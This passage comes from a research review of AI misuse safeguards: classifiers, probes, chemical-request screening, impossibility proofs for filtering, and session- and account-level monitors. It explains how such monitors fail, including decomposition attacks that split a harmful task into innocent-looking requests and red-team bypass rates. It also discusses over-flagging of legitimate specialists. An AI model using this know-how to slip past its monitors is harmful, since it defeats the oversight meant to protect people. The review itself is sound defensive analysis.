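| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight questions. The vulnerability rates rest on small counts. Red-teamers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, where about four would be expected at the older rate. The evidence is firmer for the three newer systems combined, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts compared with about 19 at the older rate, although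 the questions and rewards changed between rounds. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues stress the fall from the 0.38% reported for the original system, but in their comparison the separate checks refused only 0.073% of traffic.

These results are also weak evidence about short answers. Only detailed answers counted as successes, and a single line that supplied one missing parameter would probably have met too few of the grading criteria. Even if a system is very good at preventing complete instructions, we may not know how often it lets through the last missing detail.

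### Google's probes for Gemini

Google also combines probes with language models, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) covers only the user's input. Its probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the two-stage version, the probe decides the clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can clear an exchange on its own but needs the second classifier before a refusal. Google's best combination used the language model for about 8% of requests and had a lower weighted error than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

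To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of mistake by how bad they judged it to be: 50 for a false flag on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false flag on a legitimate security request. In line with these weights, the probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of short, harmless security requests that resembled attacks. Someone who sent 20 such requests in a day could expect at least one false flag. The false-flag rate was 11.5% for harmless security conversations with several turns.

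The probe missed 8.6% of short attack requests and 26% of attacks that became clear only over several turns. It scores only inputs, so these figures leave open whether the model's answer would have revealed the attack. They do show that the overall false positive rate can be low while people in one profession bear much of the burden of false positives.

### Does answer length affect accuracy?

No published experiment seems to have held a request constant and compared a classifier's accuracy on complete short and long answers to it. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, come closest. Their system gives each token a conditional probability of harm, q, and combines these into a running risk score:

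R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ)

The score can only rise as the answer gets longer, so a short harmful answer needs much higher scores per token than a long one to trigger the alarm. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, a 200-token answer triggers the alarm if every token scores about 0.0035. A ten-token answer needs about 0.067 per token, and a one-token answer needs 0.5.

Garg and colleagues separately divided harmful and harmless answers into five equal groups by length. On one of their two datasets, most false positives came from the longest fifth of harmless answers, both for TRACE and for the rival system Kelp. This fits the formula, but the pattern on the other dataset was less regular. The short and long answers were also responses to different requests, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length.

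Mishra and colleagues held the exchange constant and varied how much of a longer answer the classifier received. They measured performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier finds harmful cases without many false flags. With the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-answer performance, and most of the gain usually came within the first 10%. A classifier may therefore not need much text, but the opening of a long answer often shows whether the model is refusing or complying, and an answer that is just one number has no such opening.

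The cyber probe of Alfano and colleagues allows another indirect comparison. In recorded agent sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. On single requests, it caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. The probe was trained on long sessions and the single requests came from another source, so missing context is only one possible reason for the drop. At low false positive rates, three general language models separated harmful from harmless single requests better than the probe did.

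### Separating the action from the substance

In some technical fields, the request reveals so much about the possible harm that the length of the answer hardly matters. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li et al., 2026) presents a safeguard for language models connected to chemical tools. The researchers first audited 22 models, asking each one to identify a compound in one conversation and to give practical help with it in another. Identifying a compound as regulated evidently made little difference to whether a model helped with it. Models gave substantial help in 73.2% of cases where they had mentioned that the compound was regulated and 77.8% where they had not, a difference within the margin of error.

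General harm classifiers also failed to distinguish high-risk compounds from controls. Shao and colleagues gave three classifiers the same requests, in various wordings, about 13 compounds of each kind. One let through 74% of the high-risk requests and 66% of the control requests, so it blocked control requests more often. The other two let through more than 90% of both.

The harm in a chemical request depends on both the compound and the requested action. The same compound can appear in a safety question and in a request to make it, and the same action may be routine with one compound and dangerous with another. A single harm score combines these two factors, whereas ChemGuard-MS assesses them separately. A small language model sorts the requested action into one of four classes: describing a compound, protecting people from it, making or changing it, or obtaining it. Other software checks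 the compound against official registries and estimates its risk from its structure, physical properties and predicted biological activity.

Fixed rules combine the results. They allow requests for description or protection, whatever the compound. They block a request to make or obtain a compound if the compound has been flagged, hold the request for review if the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, and otherwise allow it. Training made the action label almost independent of the compound's name. Inserting names changed 11.4% of the untrained model's labels and 0.06% of the trained model's.

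The main test combined 64 request templates with 492 compounds. ChemGuard-MS blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain the high-risk compounds and held the rest for review. It allowed 98.3% of requests for description or protection. The mistakes in that group all came from two templates, one about explaining an approval form and one about editing a text, which contained words associated with making or obtaining chemicals. The system interfered more with ordinary practical work, blocking or holding 25.1% of requests to make or obtain the reference compounds, mostly because it could not confirm a compound's identity or source.

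Shao and colleagues examined the templates' wording during development, so real users' requests may be harder to sort. The compound screening has a clearer weakness with new core structures. In a test using only records available before each compound came under control, two of the screening measures caught 98.3% of compounds with a familiar core structure but 67.3% of those with a new one.

ChemGuard-MS can block a request for a single value as easily as a request for a ten-page answer, but only if the request reveals both the compound and the action. It allows descriptive questions about every compound, so students and safety officers can still ask them, but it doesn't assess how a reader will use the answers.

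### What a flag means when harm is rare

The lower the base rate, the larger the share of flags that are false. With a base rate of π, recall of r and a false positive rate of f, a classifier's precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. In a million exchanges, it would correctly flag about 9 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct. Perfect recall would raise this to only about 1%. For half of the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

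The same reasoning limits the precision of Anthropic's final system, which flagged 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. If one in 100,000 was harmful, at most 2% of the flags could have been correct, even with perfect recall. The true base rate is unknown and probably varies widely between subjects. Low precision may be acceptable when a flag only leads to a second check or the loss of one answer, but low-precision flags are a poor basis for conclusions about the person who asked.

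### When the exchange looks ordinary

A more basic limit appears when people with good and bad intentions have the same exchange with the model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an exchange is harmful after someone has examined it are

odds before × (probability of the exchange from a harmful user / probability from a harmless user)

If harmful and harmless users are equally likely to ask a question and receive its answer, the ratio is 1, and examining the exchange doesn't change the probability that the user is harmful. A classifier gives identical exchanges the same score, so it blocks either all of them or none. Blocking answers about the boiling point of water would stop every harmful user who asks, but it would also stop every cook and schoolchild who asks. Formal results on filters go further, but this limit follows from the classifier having no information beyond the exchange.

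Published accuracy figures can leave out passages whose harm depends on something outside the text. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label each passage by working through a series of policy questions. When uncertainty over a question led to conflicting verdicts, they left the passage unlabelled and excluded it from the evaluation. This is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but it removes many of the passages that depend on outside context.

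Companies can respond to uncertainty by lowering the score at which a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic calls the additional blocked requests a safety margin, and acknowledges that many are harmless uses it would prefer to allow. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for its model Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

When the safeguards flag a biology question to Fable 5, the system switches to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in testing. Anthropic expected the biggest difference on everyday health and education questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. A reduction this large suggests that the earlier safeguards had restricted many legitimate users, but it does not show whether the update also let more harmful requests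 through.

A stricter blocking threshold works best when harmful requests resemble one another. It can then catch more of them while blocking a known share of similar but legitimate questions. If nothing distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones, a stricter threshold blocks the same proportion of both.

### Why many short answers can still be recognised

Defenders of classifiers can reply that dangerous short answers are rarely as ordinary as the boiling point of water. Someone who lacks a single step usually has to describe the rest of the process to get a useful answer, and that description may be specific enough to identify the aim. For example, the answer "220" means little alone. But if the user had asked for the oven temperature for a particular loaf at a particular stage of baking, an exchange classifier would easily recognise that the user is baking bread, even though the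 answer is predictable and one token long.

Good evidence supports this reply. ChemGuard-MS can restrict practical help with high-risk compounds using only the request, and Alfano and colleagues' probe caught more than two thirds of harmful single requests even at its stricter setting. Mishra and colleagues also found that a classifier can learn a lot from the prompt once it has trained on the right labels. A harm classifier can therefore work on short, low-entropy answers if its decision rule can respond to a few tokens.

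The reply is weaker as a claim about users' intentions. Suppose one in 100,000 users is harmful, and a harmful user is 1,000 times as likely as a harmless one to ask a specialised question. Bayes' rule then gives only about a 1% chance that someone who asks it means harm. That might be enough to justify withholding a dangerous answer, since few harmless users would need it, but about 99 of every 100 people refused would be innocent.

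The reply also assumes that the description and the missing step appear in the same request, but a split task can put them in separate requests. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested existing harm classifiers on split computer tasks. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the first steps. When the classifiers received all the steps together, the best one, Llama Guard 3, flagged 27% of the tasks. Three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%, and the largest did about as well as a version one-thirteenth its size. More context helped, but these classifiers made little use of it.

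## Is there a proof that checking outputs one by one cannot suffice?

Better training might fix classifiers' poor results on split tasks, but a proof can show whether some failures would remain however good the classifiers became. Two groups of researchers have published such proofs. One shows limits on what a cap on each answer can guarantee about many answers together. The other shows that some models can produce harmful text that no practical filter would recognise. Both depend on assumptions that matter a great deal when answers are short and predictable.

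### Measuring what a questioner learns

Tests of safeguards usually check whether a model produced a forbidden text. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how far a model's answers move someone towards a forbidden conclusion. Suppose Maria is trying to find out which of four restaurants her friends have chosen for her surprise party. She considers all four equally likely, so her belief in the right one starts at 25%. A friend who mentions that the place has a garden may raise it to 50% without naming the restaurant.

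If p₀ is the questioner's belief in the forbidden conclusion before an exchange and p₁ is the belief afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is

p₁ log₂(p₁ / p₀)

The remark about the garden leaks 0.5 bits, and moving from 25% to certainty leaks 2 bits. The formula multiplies the logarithm by p₁ because the ratio alone can be misleading. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but only the first gives the questioner a usable answer. Multiplying by p₁ gives about 2.9 bits for the first and 0.03 bits for the second.

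Short, predictable answers can leak a lot because leakage depends on the reader's uncertainty, not the model's. If a model is almost certain to reply "100" to a question, the answer has close to zero entropy, but a reader who had thought 1,000 values equally likely still learns about 10 bits from it.

A model may give different answers to the same question, and there may be several forbidden conclusions. Glukhov and colleagues therefore define the expected leakage as

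I = Σₕ P(h) Σₐ p(a | h) log₂( p(a | h) / p(a) )

Here h is a possible record of the questions and answers, P(h) is its probability, and a runs over the forbidden conclusions. The formula resembles mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, except that mutual information counts every conclusion. If Maria becomes convinced of the wrong restaurant, the formula doesn't count it, because the friends have no reason to mind.

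### From one answer to many

A (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism is any procedure for changing or withholding answers that keeps the expected leakage I over k exchanges to at most ε. This limit must hold for every choice of k questions and every starting belief in a specified set.

Checking every combination of k questions quickly becomes impractical. Glukhov and colleagues therefore ask what follows if a mechanism caps each exchange at ε without access to the others, as when someone asks the questions in separate conversations. They prove that the total leakage satisfies

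I ≤ kε + D

D = I(x₂; x₁ | a) + I(x₃; x₁, x₂ | a) + … + I(xₖ; x₁, …, xₖ₋₁ | a)

Each term of D measures how closely one exchange, x, is tied to the earlier ones once the conclusion, a, is fixed.

Suppose each of 20 answers may leak at most 0.1 bits. The total leak can then reach 2 bits, plus D. A leak of 0.1 bits would raise Maria's belief from 25% to only about 31%, but 2 bits would raise it to certainty. So a rule that limits each answer to a small leak cannot guarantee that she won't work out the restaurant.

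D matters because answers can reveal more together than separately. One friend tells Maria that the party will be where Anna had her birthday, and another mentions that Anna had hers at the Lemon Tree. If Maria knew neither fact, each answer alone leaks nothing about the restaurant, but the two together reveal it. In this case kε is zero and D accounts for all the leakage.

D is zero if the forbidden conclusion determines every answer, or if the answers are independent of one another given the conclusion. Predictable wording does not guarantee either condition. For example, anyone who knew where Anna had her birthday would give much the same answer, but the location of Maria's party does not determine that answer.

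The theorem gives an upper bound, so 20 such answers could leak less than 2 bits, for example if they all repeat the same hint. The theorem also does not rule out using a stricter cap on each answer. If D is zero, a cap of 0.005 bits per answer would limit 20 answers to a total of 0.1 bits. The problem with such a strict cap is its effect on ordinary users.

### The cost in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues analyse a simple mechanism that gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty one. If an unprotected answer could leak at most L bits, the mechanism meets the cap when

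t = ε / L

or t = 1 if L is already below ε. An empty reply is no use to anyone, so the average usefulness of the model falls to a fraction t of what it was. With L = 2 bits and a cap of 0.1 bits, users get a real answer one time in 20. If the cap is 0.005 bits, they get one time in 400.

A further theorem limits all mechanisms, including cleverer ones that might waste fewer answers. The information a harmless user gains from one answer is at most the sum of ε, the user's remaining uncertainty about their own question once the forbidden conclusion is settled, and how far the answer moves a malicious questioner towards permitted conclusions. The bound uses whichever malicious question and starting belief make this sum smallest.

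In the dual-use case, Maria's caterer needs to know the restaurant, which is the fact the friends want to keep from Maria. Once the restaurant is known, the caterer has no uncertainty left, so the first quantity is zero. A mechanism that cannot distinguish Maria from the caterer must leave the caterer knowing almost as little as Maria, except where an answer would steer Maria towards a wrong guess. Someone who only wants to know whether restaurants in the area allow dogs may lose much less.

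The same paper includes some evidence that permitted answers can together reveal a harmful one in practice. The test used 99 multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that the classifier Llama Guard 3 had flagged as unsafe. Answers to related questions leaked more information on average than attempts to force a direct reply in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. However, multiple-choice questions list the possible answers, which makes the right one easier to infer than it would be without a list.

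### Harmful content that a filter cannot uncover

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies a different obstacle. Its main proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of step-by-step computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Nobody has proved that the standard puzzle is this hard, but decades of experience in cryptography support the assumption.

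One theorem shows that, for some models, someone can disguise harmful requests so that no prompt filter running much faster than the model can tell them from harmless ones. Uncovering the real request takes computing time that the model has and the filter lacks. This gap in computing power is realistic because large filters are slow and expensive, and developers usually make filters much smaller than the models they protect.

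Another theorem concerns filters that check outputs. For any model whose output is varied enough, there is an altered model with a similar running time, and a measure of harm by which the altered model's outputs are harmful and the original's are harmless. No efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if it runs for longer than the model. Detecting the harm requires a much larger computation, which in the proof takes place in the outside world, where someone uses the output.

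These theorems show that such models exist but don't show that today's models are among them. An earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), concedes that the constructed model may behave in a contrived way. The measure of harm in the output theorem is also part of the construction. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter built without access to a model's internals should work for any model. They add that flaws that once seemed artificial have led to real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

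The theorem on prompts also has some practical support. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used the gap between filter and model to get forbidden information from several commercial chatbots. Their method needed no advanced cryptography.

A company that monitors its own model has an advantage over the outside filters in these theorems because it can read the model's internals. Anthropic and Google use probes that read the model's activations, and Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires this kind of access. The impossibility results therefore don't apply to such probes, although the proofs don't guarantee that the probes will work.

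### Why the entropy condition matters

The output theorem requires the entropy of the model's output to satisfy

H(M) ≥ c × p(λ)

where c is a positive constant, p is a polynomial and λ is the security parameter, which corresponds roughly to the length of a cryptographic key. The condition is there because hidden content has to occupy choices that the writer is free to make, as a watermark does. At 0.16 bits per token, even 128 bits, a common key length, would take 800 tokens. If a question has only one possible answer, the entropy is zero and the theorem does not apply.

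The theorem on prompts requires harmless prompts to be varied but sets no condition on the answer, so it could cover a disguised request for a single number. In that case, however, the obstacle would be the disguise rather than the predictability of the answer.

An ordinary question about the boiling point of water has nothing hidden in it. It is hard to judge because context is missing. Ball and colleagues recommend more computing power and access to the model's internals, but neither would supply that context. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when a harmful task is split into requests that harmless users also send, better classification of each request alone cannot resolve the ambiguity.

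For short, predictable answers, the most relevant proof is the simple one that a classifier must give identical exchanges the same score. Glukhov and colleagues add that harmless-looking answers may combine into something a per-answer limit was meant to prevent. The cryptographic theorems are more striking but less relevant here.

### How much can imperfect filters achieve?

None of these proofs estimates how often the difficult cases arise. A filter that misses one harmful answer in a billion offers no more of a guarantee than one that misses one in ten, but it is far more effective in practice. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that existing filters could often block most known methods of getting past a model's safeguards, especially methods designed without filters in mind.

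Experiments by Ball and colleagues also show that filtering partly works. They ran 1,097 adversarial prompts through Llama Guard 2, which let 34% through. They then used the same filter to check three models' replies to those prompts, and it passed 59% to 67% of them. So only about 20% to 23% of the original prompts passed the first check and led to a reply that passed the second. That is far too many for a dangerous subject, but much better than having no filter.

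Giving filters more computation may bring diminishing returns. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested several kinds of filter with increasing amounts of computation. The rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. They identified harm largely by keywords, so measurement errors may account for some of the remaining rate.

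Defenders of filters can therefore argue that no single safeguard has to be perfect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach, called defence in depth, as having several protections so that safety can survive the failure of some. Nuclear plants, for instance, combine reliable normal operation with surveillance and emergency plans. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for AI systems. If layer i misses a share mᵢ of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

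m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Three layers that each miss 10% would together miss only 0.1%.

Real layers tend to fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier test of seven defences on one model, in which the failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. For two layers that each miss a share m of attacks, with a correlation of φ between their failures, the share that both miss is

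m² + φm(1 − m)

If m is 10%, two independent layers would both miss 1% of attacks. With the measured correlations, they would both miss between 3.7% and 7.8%. Almost all the correlations disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the layers failed together largely because the same attacks were hard for all of them.

Ordinary-looking exchanges are an extreme case of this. If every layer receives only the same question and answer, they all lack the same context, and a third classifier may add almost nothing to the first two. The layers need different evidence, such as the user's earlier requests, for their failures to become more independent.

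## How can weak signs be added up over a session or an account?

A request that looks harmless alone can be slightly more common among people who plan harm than among everyone else. One such request is very weak evidence of intent to harm, but a monitor that stores earlier requests can combine the evidence from many.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose one user in 100,000 is pursuing harm, and a monitor looks for signs that are each three times as likely to come from a harmful user as from a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, each independent sign multiplies the odds by three:

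odds after n signs = (1 / 99,999) × 3ⁿ

| Independent signs | Chance that the user is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 11 | 64% |
| 15 | 99.3% |

If we check only one request, the top row applies, and about one flag in 33,000 would be correct. Eleven signs bring the odds above even. We can add the signs up in bits by taking logarithms. Each sign is worth log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and even odds require about 16.6.

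Requests without the sign are also evidence. If the sign appears in 30% of a harmful user's requests and 10% of a harmless user's, each request without it multiplies the odds that the user is harmful by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Eleven signs in eleven requests are very suspicious, but eleven in 110 are what we would expect from a harmless user, since a harmful one would produce about 33. A monitor that counts the signs but ignores the requests without them will eventually flag anyone who uses the service enough.

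*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits Abraham Wald with the classic method for evidence that arrives piece by piece, the sequential probability ratio test of 1945. The investigator multiplies the likelihood ratios together, accuses the suspect if the product reaches an upper limit, clears them if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for more evidence. For recall r and false positive rate f, the limits are roughly r/f and (1 − r)/(1 − f). With 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the upper limit is 900, which seven signs in a row would exceed. But if one user in 100,000 is harmful, a user with seven signs has only a 2% chance of being harmful, so a company that wants most of its accusations to be correct needs a much higher limit.

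Wald's test assumes that the suspect is harmful or harmless throughout, but a person whom the monitor clears in January may start planning harm in June. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which looks for the moment when behaviour departs from its usual pattern. A standard method of this kind, which goes back to work by E. S. Page in 1954, keeps a running total:

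Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log₂ of the latest ratio)

The monitor raises an alarm when W passes a chosen limit. In the example, a request with the sign adds about 1.6 bits to W, and one without it subtracts about 0.4. Because W never falls below zero, years of harmless use cannot offset a sudden run of suspicious requests. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

### Honest users who show the same signs

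Eleven signs count in full only if, even after we know about the others, each is still three times as likely to appear with a harmful user as with a harmless one. That is rarely true, because one person's requests tend to share a subject and a purpose. A toxicologist who asks how one poison affects the liver will probably ask about other poisons, and a security researcher who asks about one software flaw will probably ask about the next. Their later questions add little evidence beyond the first.

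Suppose the first sign multiplies the odds by three but each later one multiplies them by only 1.2. Eleven signs then multiply the odds by 3 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 19, and the chance that the user is harmful is about one in 5,400. A monitor that wrongly treated the signs as independent would put that chance at 64%.

Adding up signs cannot separate people who behave the same way, even if the calculation is correct. Suppose that of every 100,000 users, one is harmful and 100 are specialists whose work produces the same signs equally often. At least 100 out of every 101 people flagged will be innocent, however long monitoring continues, unless the monitor uses a sign that is more common in one group than the other.

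*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) measured false alarms on 28 simulated histories of an AI agent's work. Fourteen were ordinary, and 14 contained honest specialist work that resembled an attack. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each session separately, it wrongly flagged three of the ordinary histories and nine of the look-alikes. When it read each full history at once, it flagged none of the ordinary histories but still flagged seven look-alikes. The best set-up, which gave the model only a selection of messages, flagged three look-alikes. With so few cases, the ranking of the three set-ups is uncertain, but all of them flagged more look-alikes than ordinary histories.

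### Rereading the conversation at every turn

The most direct way to combine requests is to give a language model the conversation so far at every turn and ask whether the requests together serve a harmful aim. Researchers call this a sequential monitor. It doesn't need to calculate odds explicitly, and it can pick up connections that wouldn't show up in a count of signs, such as when three ordinary questions together suggest that someone is planning a surprise party.

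In 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed such a monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They split harmful agent tasks into steps that looked harmless, had people check the results, and scored the list of user requests as it grew. A flag counted as a success if it came at or before the step that made the harmful aim achievable. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

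Pramod and colleagues reused these tasks in their benchmark and ran nine of Yueh-Han and colleagues' prompts alongside monitors of their own. They used the model Gemma 4 to turn the tasks into 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations, including the assistant's actions. They measured recall and how often the first flag fell within the "harm window", which runs from the assistant's first harmful step to when it carries out the overall aim. The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 4, with false positives capped at 10% of harmless conversations.

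| What the monitor judges | Recall | First flag within the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the aim behind the requests | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the assistant's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a model has extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |
| All requests so far (Yueh-Han and colleagues' basic prompt) | 94% | 14% |
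| All requests so far, with step-by-step reasoning | 95% | 26% |

Rereading the conversation cut the share of missed attacks from 22% to about 4%. This is good evidence that earlier messages help, although a single model wrote all the conversations and real attackers may behave differently. The 10% cap is also far too high for real traffic, where harmful conversations are rare.

A company that wants a much lower false positive rate needs a lot of harmless data to set its threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a rule that keeps the expected false positive rate at or below ε. If the monitor flags a share R of n harmless test cases, the threshold is acceptable when

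(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the company needs at least 999 harmless test cases, and with exactly 999 the monitor must not flag any of them. The cases must also resemble real use. Setting a threshold for an account monitor can take far more conversations than for single answers, because a whole session or account counts as one case.

Rereading also takes a lot of computation. In a conversation of n equally long turns, a sequential monitor processes n(n + 1)/2 turns' worth of text. For 20 turns, that is 210 instead of 20. Storing the results of earlier computation reduces the work, and so does giving the monitor a running memory. The cyber probe of Alfano and colleagues is a small recurrent network, so it updates an internal state at each token instead of starting again from the beginning. With the probe on an extra graphics processor and 64 people using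 the system at once, the main model's output slowed by only 0.6%.

### Carrying evidence from one session to the next

A sequential monitor loses its accumulated evidence when the user opens a new conversation. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for monitors that keep evidence across conversations. In its scenario, the attacker has a weak model without safeguards, which cannot complete the harmful task, and access to a strong model with safeguards, which would refuse the whole task but may help with harmless-looking parts. The defender can link all of a person's requests to one account across sessions.

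To fit this situation, a question had to meet three criteria. Weak models had to get it wrong in most attempts, safety-trained models had to refuse it, and strong models willing to answer had to agree on the answer. Older test sets often failed one of the first two. For example, two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading set, so it could not test a defence against requests that models normally refuse. About 1% of the candidate questions met all three criteria, leaving 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity.

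Brown and colleagues first tested whether a classifier could tell from a single request if it was part of a question that models refuse or part of a similar question that they normally answer. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60 on these partial requests, little better than guessing. Training on examples of the same kind raised the AUROC to 0.76.

A stateful defence keeps some of a user's past requests and blocks the user if these add up to evidence of misuse. The simplest version, which kept fewer than 100 of the latest requests, worked when about half of the requests were harmful but failed when many harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of its memory. An improved version kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from histories of 10 to 400 and asked a language model to judge them together. The AUROC of the trained Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while that of the larger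 Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters rose from 0.71 to 0.86. So most of the benefit depended on a model that could make sense of the combined requests.

Adding harmless requests still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier that Brown and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that the memory keeps only a user's most alarming requests. When it keeps 30 out of 400, the model never receives the other 370, which might show that the user is a student or a safety officer.

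*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) avoids counting the same kind of evidence repeatedly. Experts first list the components someone would need for a particular harmful aim. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components they contain. The monitor adds these to the account's checklist and flags the account when the list is complete enough. For the surprise party, the components might be a cake, an arrival time and a room. Ten questions about cakes would fill only one of the three places, so the method partly solves the problem of dependent signs.

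The test covered 336 scenarios, drawn from real chatbot conversations and simulated attacks. All three monitors in the table used the same language model.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages judged together | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet's checklist | about 95% | 75.0% |

Combining sessions clearly helped, but the checklist did only slightly better than the 20-message memory. If half of the scenarios were attacks, it caught about five more of them. On the same assumption, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless scenarios. At that rate, if one account in 100,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 4,800 would be correct. Ordinary users might trigger fewer false alarms, since some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks.

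Isak and Dressman track what users have obtained because anyone can invent an innocent reason for a request. This makes the monitor harder to mislead, but a researcher who needs the same components for honest work will fill in the same checklist. Since the monitor never removes items from the checklist, people who use the service for years may also complete it by accident. And the monitor can detect only aims that experts have already broken down into components.

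In the test by Azarafrooz, letting a model with a large memory read everything worked badly on the harder set of 26 simulated attacks, many of which someone had reworded to look like authorised work. The model detected 13 attacks from the full histories and 14 when it judged each session separately. In six cases it recognised an attack from a single session but missed it in the full history, even though no history filled more than 15% of the model's reading capacity. The few suspicious messages apparently had less influence among so many harmless ones. When a ranking program first selected up to 50 messages, the model detected 19 attacks. Selecting messages seems to help, although it can remove evidence in the user's favour.

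### Summarising an account's activity

Anthropic summarizes activity so that more of it can be reviewed at once. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and its safety staff expected some harms to be visible only across many interactions. For example, clicking a button on a website may be part of a software test or of a "click farm", which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. An ordinary classifier reduces each interaction to a score, which loses the information needed to tell the two apart. It also mainly detects harms that its developers anticipated.

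Hierarchical summarization, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described in February 2025, works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred. It records what the user seemed to want and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and points to typical interactions.
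3. Human reviewers read the reports with the most worrying ratings. If they agree that something may be wrong, they check the interactions that the report points to and a random sample of others.

The random sample is useful because the model may have picked only the interactions that support its conclusion. The model also has instructions to report clear harms missing from its list, and it found some.

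Human raters judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures do not cover the reports on whole accounts, which involve more inference and are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues say those reports were highly reliable in practice, but give no error rate. The figures also come from computer-use sessions, so they don't measure how often a summary would preserve one crucial value from a long conversation. If a summary omitted that value, someone who read only the report would not know the user had received it.

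Anthropic's Clio groups many conversations by topic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It summarises the topic of each conversation, converts the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when the topics are similar, and groups neighbouring lists into clusters. A model then names the clusters and arranges them from broad categories to narrow ones. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category.

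Clio shows how large numbers of people use Claude, whereas hierarchical summarization examines one user's activity in depth. Clio can also reveal coordinated activity across accounts. But one person who asks for one dangerous value will not form a cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Clio can still improve other monitors by showing where they make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues grouped conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, then looked for groups that another model rated harmless. They found programming questions related to security or networking, job applications, and statistics for fighting monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. These errors have the same cause each time, so they don't average out. If an account monitor adds up such flags, a network engineer or a keen Dungeons & Dragons player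 will look more suspicious with every conversation.

### Blocking in real time and reviewing later

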